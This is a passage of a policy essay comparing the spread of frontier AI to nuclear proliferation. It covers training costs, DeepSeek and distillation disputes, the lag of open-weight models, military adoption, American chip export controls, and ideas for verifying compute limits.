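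More developers would qualify under a standard based on what models can do. Dasdan credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with reaching frontier-level reasoning in early 2025 through far more efficient training, and takes this as evidence that money and hardware do not fully protect the leaders. Including DeepSeek adds China as a second country. Lowering the standard further would add more companies and probably more countries, but those companies would be further behind the leaders.

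The number of models above a compute threshold depends on whether the threshold is fixed or moves. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to use more than 10²⁶ operations. If current trends continue, there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. One company may release several of them, so there may be fewer developers than models. The count above a fixed threshold can only rise, because a model that has crossed it never drops out. A fixed threshold suits a government worried about a particular dangerous ability, because that ability stays dangerous however many better models exist.

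A relative threshold is better for judging who could win a race. Suppose a developer counts as near the frontier if its largest run used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run anywhere. When the compute used in the largest runs grows 4.2-fold a year, a developer that matches the leader and then stops scaling up will fall below this threshold after about nineteen months. GPT-4's run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations was among the largest in 2023, but within two years Grok 3 had used nearly twenty times as much compute. Countries did not have to keep up with the leader in this way to become nuclear states. Britain became one with its first bomb in 1952, although that bomb was years behind the American designs.

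### The input that limits entry

Compute is now the main limit on entry at the frontier, because a newcomer can collect text and hire researchers faster than it can get enough advanced chips in a powered data centre like New Carlisle. It can rent capacity instead of owning a site. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which now runs the Colossus data centres, rents some of its capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google. But renting on this scale requires committing a great deal of money in advance and finding a willing supplier. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year.

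Money is the first obstacle for almost everyone who wants to train the most capable AI models, but the richest now face other obstacles too. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft lowered its planned investment for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. A foreign government with the money would face the same delays, and the US government might also stop it from buying the chips.

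The best argument for ranking know-how above chips is that a company with plenty of chips but poor methods would waste them, much as Libya wasted its centrifuge parts. OpenAI also improved on GPT-4.5 with a smaller final training run for GPT-5, which suggests that better methods can replace some compute. But OpenAI's research compute was growing quickly at the time, and its researchers had to test their ideas on chips to learn which ones worked. A rival that wanted to find better methods without copying them would also have needed a large supply of chips.

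## Copying AI models and putting them to military use

Once a developer has paid for a training run, it has a file that anyone can copy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights. Most take up only four bits each, so the model needs roughly a terabyte and fits on a portable hard drive. A second copy costs little more than the drive. Every nuclear bomb, by contrast, needs its own fissile material, so each additional uranium bomb in 1945 still cost about $97 million by Ord's estimate.

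Copying is also hard to notice. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that intelligence agencies can fairly easily spot reactors, centrifuges and scientists moving across borders, but almost nothing can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. Running a copy still takes advanced chips, but far fewer than training the model did. A single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has just enough memory to hold V4-Pro.

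A follower can catch up with the leading developers by downloading an open-weight model, distilling an existing model, stealing a model's weights, or training its own model once better methods have made that cheaper.

### How fast training gets cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute, but estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a well-known image-recognition model from 2012 halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving time of 8 months, or 2.8 times a year, with an uncertainty range of 14 to 5 months, or 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the gain was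 about four times a year.

Cheaper chips add to these gains. The growth rates that Pilz and colleagues found imply that each year a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before. Combined with a threefold gain in methods, this lowers the price about fourfold.

Progress can look much faster when individual models are compared. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5, trained with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, scored 150 in August 2025. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 with about an eleventh of the compute. But the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and distillation may explain part of the difference in compute.

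If a capability costs $1 billion to train today and that cost falls by a factor of *r* every year, it will cost $1 billion / *r*ᵗ after *t* years.

| Years from now | Price if it falls threefold a year | Price if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $333 million | $167 million |
| 2 | $111 million | $28 million |
| 3 | $37 million | $4.6 million |
| 4 | $12 million | $770,000 |
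| 5 | $4.1 million | $130,000 |

At first only the richest companies and some states can pay for the run. After two years at the slower rate, many medium-sized states could afford it. The price falls to $30 million, the highest estimate for Aum Shinrikyo's sarin plant, after a little over three years at the slower rate and about two at the faster one. But these prices cover a single successful run by someone who already has the latest methods and can get the chips. Aum could afford its plant but never got it working properly.

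### DeepSeek's $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek is the best-known example of cheap training. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training V3, a model it described as comparable to the leading American ones, at $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this from 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which works out at about 57 days of training. Part of the saving came from using only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion weights for each token and doing much of the arithmetic at low precision.

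The chip-hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million hours, using a general formula based on the model's size and training data. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on better chips and performed no better. V3 also fits the general fall in prices. GPT-4 cost roughly $80 million to train at chip rental prices, and V3 surpassed it 21 months later for about a fourteenth of that, which means the cost fell by a factor of roughly 4.5 a year.

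But the $5.576 million covers only the final training run, as DeepSeek said. It excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, methods and data. OpenAI's total research compute in 2024 cost about ten times as much as its final runs. If the same ratio held for DeepSeek, its compute would have cost about $56 million. The $5.576 million also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. The cost of Colossus implies a price of about $35,000 a chip. At that price, a cluster of 2,048 chips would cost about $70 million, and DeepSeek owned more than that one cluster. In January 2025 the analyst firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in chips.

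Other developers have made similar points about their own costs. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an American open model with 32 billion weights, calculates that training the model would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. It cautions that the figure mostly reflects applying the best recipe once, and that research ideas could have made the work take much longer.

Nvidia made the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with American export limits. The United States banned its sale to China in October 2023. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek tested a faster way of running V4 on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. This may make DeepSeek less dependent on American hardware for serving users, but it does not show that the company trained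 V4 on Chinese chips.

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, with 49 billion weights active per token. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active weight per token, gives a training compute of about 10²⁵ operations. That is three times the figure for V3 but about 2 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

### Starting from an open-weight model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can skip most of the training. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the chips and hours that several projects used. The dollar figures below use DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour for every chip, which is probably too low for the newer ones.

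| Model | Starting point | Chip-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B (Switzerland) | Nothing | 6 million | $12 million |
| SEA-LION 70B (Singapore) | Meta's Llama | 76,000 | $150,000 |
| SEA-LION 9B (Singapore) | Google's Gemma | 1,350 | $2,700 |

The Singaporean developers trained Meta's and Google's models further on text from their region. Their larger model has the same number of weights as the Swiss one but took about an eightieth of the chip-hours to make. An army could likewise download a model and train it further on its own manuals and reports.

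The supply of such models depends on whether a few companies are willing to give them away. Meta championed open release in 2024 but had moved away from it by 2026, while several Chinese companies became more open after DeepSeek's success. A company that stops publishing new models cannot recall those it has already released.

### Distillation and the accusations against DeepSeek

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. DeepSeek used its reasoning model, R1, to improve V3, and used R1's output to train several versions of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores with R1's:

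| Model | Active weights | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller the model distilled from R1, the less of R1's ability it kept. Epoch AI thinks distillation can probably reduce the compute needed for a broad set of abilities several-fold, but doubts that the saving reaches tenfold. Distillation alone would therefore probably not close the gap between Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined. Distilled models may also do better on the benchmarks their makers aimed at than on other work, and learning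 to reason well still seems to take a lot of trial and error by the model itself. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is patchy.

American companies say that their Chinese competitors distil their models without permission. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its work and that of other American developers. Anthropic then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, noted that DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's allegations.

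The dispute grew in September. The National Security Agency and other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese companies. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. China's commerce ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of distilling Claude* reports that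 Elon Musk, who owns a competitor of Anthropic, called Anthropic "guilty" over how it had obtained its own training data.

The ministry is right that distillation is common, but the companies are accused of using false accounts to get around a ban. However, the number of exchanges does not measure how much the Chinese models gained from them, and Anthropic used its accusation to argue for chip export controls it already supported. Unauthorised distillation would not explain V3's low training cost, which was about what would be expected for a model of that size, but it could help explain why the model was so good for its size.

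### Stolen weights

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says distillation in effect steals the weights of the best American models (The Straits Times' *Anthropic says China’s AI tigers are copycats*). Stealing the actual weights would give a thief much more, because the copy would have all the original's abilities, including any that the developer keeps from the public. The 2026 accusations concern distillation, not theft of the weights themselves.

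In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted them online. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study for the American think tank RAND, Nevo and colleagues identified 38 kinds of attack that could expose a developer's weights, from bribing staff to breaking into its network. They judged that stopping the most capable states would take security measures that did not yet exist.

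China needed years to turn stolen aircraft designs into an aircraft, but stolen model weights work as soon as the thief loads them onto suitable chips. Because the weights do not include the training data or the developer's methods, the thief could adapt the model but might not be able to build its successor.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure a follower's lag as the time since the leaders first had an equally capable model. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. In October 2025, it had estimated the average at three months.

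Two government bodies test models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026, covering only computer-security tasks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields in April 2026, partly with benchmarks that outsiders could not have trained on. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a cyber index from October 2026.

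| Measured by | Abilities tested | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2026 | Reasoning | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 3–6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best open-weight models | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, including cyber | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber only | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber only | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

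The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. CAISI found that V4 looked about as capable as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report. On CAISI's full set of benchmarks, it only matched GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. An eight-month lag can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI's scores imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about twelve times V4's.

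AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and had them attack several simulated networks that had no active defenders. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. It warned that the newer result does not show whether open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

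Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) observed that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that July, rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks only ten weeks after Amodei had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did better on general benchmarks than on cyber tasks. K3's results are a good reason not to infer a follower's most dangerous abilities from its general scores.

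### Why a copy does not make its owner an equal

Anyone running a model on a large scale must still pay for the chips. AISI estimates that one long attempt on its simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten thousand such attempts a day would cost about $310 million a year with Opus and $4.3 million with V4-Pro. Many groups could afford $4.3 million, though V4-Pro made less progress. A military that cannot trust a rented service needs its own secure data centre.

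The leaders also keep improving. Suppose they spend $1 billion today and double that every year, while better methods cut the cost of any given capability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a follower can buy today's $1 billion capability for $37 million, but the leaders are spending $8 billion, or 216 times as much, with the same improved methods. Even so, an old model may be good enough for a follower that only wants to break into a poorly defended hospital network.

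Developers can also withhold dangerous abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated at its highest level of cyber risk. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. This restriction also makes distillation harder, because outsiders can't train their own models on answers the public version refuses to give.

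Such restrictions protect everyone else only until someone releases an open model with the same abilities. A user can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights, and nobody can monitor a model running on a private server. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 per attack. The best closed models may well have had this ability months earlier, but defenders still had not eliminated the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

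### Horowitz and Ding on military adoption

In his 2018 article on AI and the balance of power, Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine and expects its spread to depend on who develops it. If armed forces mostly adapt commercial AI, the technology will spread quickly and the first military to use it will not stay ahead for long. Rich countries with small populations could gain a good deal, because software can do some of the work for which they lack soldiers. If the most useful systems are specifically military, such as programs that coordinate a battle, they will spread more slowly and their first users will stay ahead for longer.

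In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries overtake their rivals more by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy than by inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine production across many industries, which it could do because it had large numbers of ordinary engineers. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe apply the idea to armed forces. They argue that electricity changed warfare in many ways, but only over decades, and they expect the same of AI.

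In both arguments, having a model is not enough. They differ on how long a lead might last, because Ding thinks a country with more skilled users can stay ahead even when everyone has the same technology. But his evidence is mostly about economies, and an army under one commander might adopt a technology faster than thousands of separate firms.

### What armed forces have done since 2025

Military use of large language models has so far relied heavily on commercial developers. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments only two. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That December it opened a website, GenAI.mil, that gave about three million military and civilian staff and contractors access to a version of Google's Gemini.

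China's armed forces have followed the same route at home. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had seen a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's models. Earlier, Chinese military researchers had adapted Meta's Llama for intelligence work without Meta's permission. This supports Horowitz's expectation that commercial AI would spread quickly between rivals. But the tenders show only what the military wants to buy, and the Norinco vehicle may never reach a unit.

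Horowitz expected battle-management systems to spread slowly, and the evidence on them is more mixed. Project Maven, which he described in 2018 as software for sorting drone footage, has grown into the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that an American army corps using the system needed roughly 20 people to match the output of a 2003 targeting cell of about 2,000. The corps had spent years practising with the system alongside its engineers. NATO took only six months to buy a version in 2025. The software spread this way much faster than Horowitz's argument would suggest, but NATO's staff still had to learn what the corps had learned.

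Ding's argument fits the American experience fairly well. The Pentagon could give three million people access to a chatbot within months, yet Steckler found eight bottlenecks slowing the US military's adoption of AI. The number of logins is also a poor measure of adoption, because someone who uses a model to tidy up emails counts the same as someone who uses it to plan supplies. Testing Ding's claim properly will take more than a year or two of use.

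If armies take years to reorganise around a new system, a four- or eight-month lag in the underlying model should rarely decide which army fights better. Cyber operations are the most likely exception, because a small expert unit can start using a new model immediately, and a few months may be enough to exploit a weakness before anyone fixes it.

Armies that rely on commercial models also give the developers some say in how the models are used. In February 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. An army that runs an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't need anyone's permission, though the model may be weaker.

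## Detecting and restricting AI programmes

Governments that want to limit who has advanced AI have concentrated on chips, because they can do little about models that anyone can download. Nuclear inspectors similarly track fissile material because they cannot control knowledge of how a bomb works.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for controlling chips. A government can count chips, withhold them and detect large concentrations of them, none of which it can do with an algorithm.

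### The few companies that make AI chips

Manufacturers print the finest chip circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. Each machine costs well over $100 million, and the Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China. TSMC in Taiwan, the largest contract chipmaker, makes Nvidia's H200 AI chip, as Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that it is in short supply.

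This is a tighter bottleneck than uranium was. The early American and British hold on high-grade ore did not last, because uranium is fairly common and other countries soon found their own, whereas a lithography machine has to be built. China is trying to build one, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. If that is right, engineers who changed employers took their know-how with them, much as Zippe did with his knowledge of centrifuges.

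Chips also lose value, whereas uranium enriched in 1945 would still make a bomb today. At the rate Cottier and colleagues assumed, an AI chip is worth about a fifth of its original price after five years. A state cut off from new chips therefore falls further behind each year, even if it keeps all the chips it has.

Chip controls limit training much better than they limit the use of a finished model. A smuggler with a few hundred chips cannot train a frontier model, but eight H200s are enough to run DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Releasing model weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

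### American export controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and equipment for making them, to China. Nvidia designed weaker versions to stay within the limits, such as the H800 that DeepSeek used, and the government then tightened the rules. In April 2025 it restricted Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, but agreed to allow sales that summer.

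President Trump went further in December 2025 and agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20 but two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions set by the January 2026 rule: shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government took a 25 percent tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

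The Chinese government then kept most of the chips out. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s under its own case-by-case licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), but made each company keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, three times the number of chips in Colossus in March 2025. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason.

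Beijing says it wants to depend less on American technology. Chinese leaders apparently think they can wait for domestic chips, or at least that relying on American ones is the greater risk. It is hard to imagine a government that wanted a bomb refusing plutonium to protect its own reactor industry.

### Smuggling and renting

In a 2025 report for the think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Fist estimated that, despite the controls, smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts the chips after they leave the first buyer. On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling and the company's sales to Megaspeed, a firm based in Singapore (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate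 Banking Committee*).

One proposed remedy is to verify a chip's approximate location. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Brass and Aarne describe a system in which a trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in mainland China. However, the test does not show who is using the chip, and a Chinese company can use one in Malaysia remotely.

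National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but seemed free to rent them in other countries. Many apparently did so, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued a rule against such rentals. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

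The rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit equals the computing power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work, and covers chips already installed if their use changes.

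With 750 such chips, a company could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take more than fifty years. The limit therefore seems suited to keeping Chinese companies from training frontier models on rented chips, but it does little to stop them training smaller ones. A company could also rent just under the limit at each of many unconnected sites. Chips spread out this way would be awkward to use for one large training run but would work well for serving a finished model to customers.

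The rule's legal basis is shaky. BIS had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. The rule tightens restrictions on chips but removes the Biden administration's export control on model weights, which nobody had enforced (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)).

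### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

The controls have almost certainly left Chinese companies with fewer advanced chips than they want. *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) reports that by May the United States had approved about 880,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested for China, and had refused ByteDance and Alibaba more than 1.1 million for data centres in Southeast Asia. These figures come from HeadTopics, a news aggregator, and need confirming. Companies may ask for more chips than they expect to get, but caution alone can't explain requests this large.

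China's own factories cannot yet fill the gap. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Its main manufacturer, SMIC, has to print fine circuits with older lithography machines, which takes more steps and spoils more chips. Huawei also obtained many processors from TSMC through another company before TSMC discovered where they were going. The United States responded by making chip factories check their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the November rule gives factories fewer ways to clear chips from designers that the government has not approved.

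Chinese AI models lag American ones by less than the difference in computing capacity would suggest. In tests from 2026, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by roughly four to eight months, although American data centres held about five times as much AI computing capacity as Chinese ones in early 2025. Open publication, distillation and good engineering probably explain much of why the lag is not longer. The chip shortage may have a clearer effect on how many customers Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run, which model tests do not measure.

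Even without the controls, Chinese companies would have had less computing capacity than American ones, because they spend less. Alibaba announced in 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years. Amazon plans to invest four times that in 2026 alone. Nobody has a good way to separate the effects of the controls from those of smaller budgets, partly because a Chinese company that expects to be refused chips has less reason to raise money for them.

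The long-term effect on China's chip industry is even harder to judge. Huang and Dario Amodei disagree about it, and both their companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Huang argues that a ban protects Chinese chipmakers from competition and pushes them to improve, while sales keep China dependent on American technology. Amodei argues that sales would help China's domestic chip industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

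China's reluctance to accept the H200 weakens Huang's case, because a country that refuses chips will not become dependent on them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). Huang could fairly reply that China learned from the earlier bans not to rely on American suppliers. If so, the chance to create dependence may have passed in 2022, and the case for restricting chipmaking machines, which China still cannot replace, is stronger than either side's case about chips.

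### What a large data centre gives away

A large data centre is much easier to find than a centrifuge plant. It turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, and it needs power lines, substations and rows of cooling units, most of them outdoors. Epoch AI estimates the size of the largest sites from satellite photographs, building permits and company statements, partly by working out how much heat the cooling equipment can remove. Anyone who can buy satellite images can do much of this without spies or inspectors.

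Smaller clusters are a different matter. Colossus drew 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, and applying that figure to other clusters gives a rough idea of their size:

| Chips | Power | What they could train |
|---|---|---|
| 750 (the limit in the American rule) | About 1 MW | DeepSeek-V3 in about five months |
| 2,048 (DeepSeek's V3 cluster) | About 3 MW | DeepSeek-V3 in 57 days |
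| 200,000 (Colossus) | 300 MW | Grok 3 in about two months |

An ordinary factory can draw 3 megawatts, so a cluster like DeepSeek's would be very hard to find from the air. A state could also divide a large training run among many such buildings, and satellite images alone would no longer reveal the programme. The developers would need fast links between the sites and would probably lose some efficiency, and a hundred sites would employ more people who might talk.

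Chip purchases are harder to hide than the buildings that house the chips. At about $35,000 per chip, as at Colossus, 100,000 chips cost $3.5 billion, and a few companies know where they first shipped those chips. Sales records help in tracking a buyer that depends on Nvidia, but they help much less with a country that makes its own chips, because its government can keep the records secret too. If China replaces American chips with domestic ones, other governments will lose much of their ability to estimate how many it has.

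Nobody can tell from outside what a data centre's chips are doing. The same cluster can train a model and answer customers' questions on the same day. The American rule exempts systems that recommend products and videos, for example, so enforcing it depends on what data centres learn and report about their customers. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Those figures would show how much computing capacity exists, but not whether its use is permitted.

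### Baker on nuclear inspection and AI

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the most detailed comparison of this kind, reaches a cautiously hopeful conclusion. It examines treaties to prevent new nuclear states, treaties limiting American and Russian weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest inspection system in wide use has had no known major failure.

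The IAEA's original, weaker agreements concentrated on sites that governments declared, and inspectors missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq even did secret work in buildings next to those they visited. Negotiators had left this gap partly because they expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and thought that most states could not master the whole fuel cycle. With AI, it is tempting to rely in the same way on satellites and on the difficulty of making chips.

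The strong record is also based on few tests. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while under the IAEA's wider powers. For 2021, the agency had still not finished checking for undeclared work in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted those powers.

Baker limits his proposal for AI to training runs that use thousands of specialised chips. Each chip would carry a mechanism such as a tamper-evident log, and inspectors would visit data centres to check the chips. Yonadav Shavit worked out a version in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights it was training, and the developer would keep a full account of the run. Inspectors could take chips at random, read the fingerprints and repeat small parts of the training to check the developer's account.

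Random checks catch large runs easily. If a fraction *f* of a country's declared chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors examine *k* of them, the chance of picking at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If a country has declared a million chips, a run on 100,000 of them gives *f* = 0.1, and 50 checks would have a more than 99 percent chance of finding it. For a run on 2,048 chips, about 1,000 checks would give an 87 percent chance. But the formula applies only to declared chips. Inspectors could check any number of those and still have no chance of finding a secret cluster, and Iraq used this gap.

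Baker expects the objections to be manageable because governments have accepted more objectionable measures. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Under the New START treaty of 2010, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. He estimates that inspecting data centres would cost very roughly the same as inspecting nuclear material, or less. Governments would first have to develop chips that show compliance without revealing anything else. They would also have to set up a limited inspection system that they could strengthen quickly after a scare, as they did with nuclear inspection after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

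*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Baker and several colleagues, goes into more detail and adds other checks, including monitoring devices attached to the chips and protection for staff who report violations. A government would then have to defeat several largely independent checks to cheat. Some of the devices do not exist yet, and nobody has tested them against a determined state.

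Fujimoto and Benz are more doubtful, because nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. For example, one treaty banned a Soviet missile that looked just like a permitted one, so inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument can show whether an AI model will behave dangerously. This is a serious objection to a treaty about what models may do, but it has less force against Baker's proposal if the rule limits how much computing a run uses, because that is a physical quantity a chip can record.

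### Why governments rarely agree to inspections

An inspection that works technically may still be unacceptable to every government. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) ask why states seldom agree to limit arms races, which cost both sides so much that both should often prefer a deal. They argue that inspections must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but whatever the inspectors learn may also help an enemy attack it.

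A deal is possible only if a state can safely allow enough openness to reassure the other side. Coe and Vaynman find this tension between openness and security in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the rivalries between the world wars and in the Cold War. Baker describes how the Soviet Union rejected inspections for the first treaties limiting its nuclear missiles because it feared espionage, so the two sides set limits on things their satellites could count.

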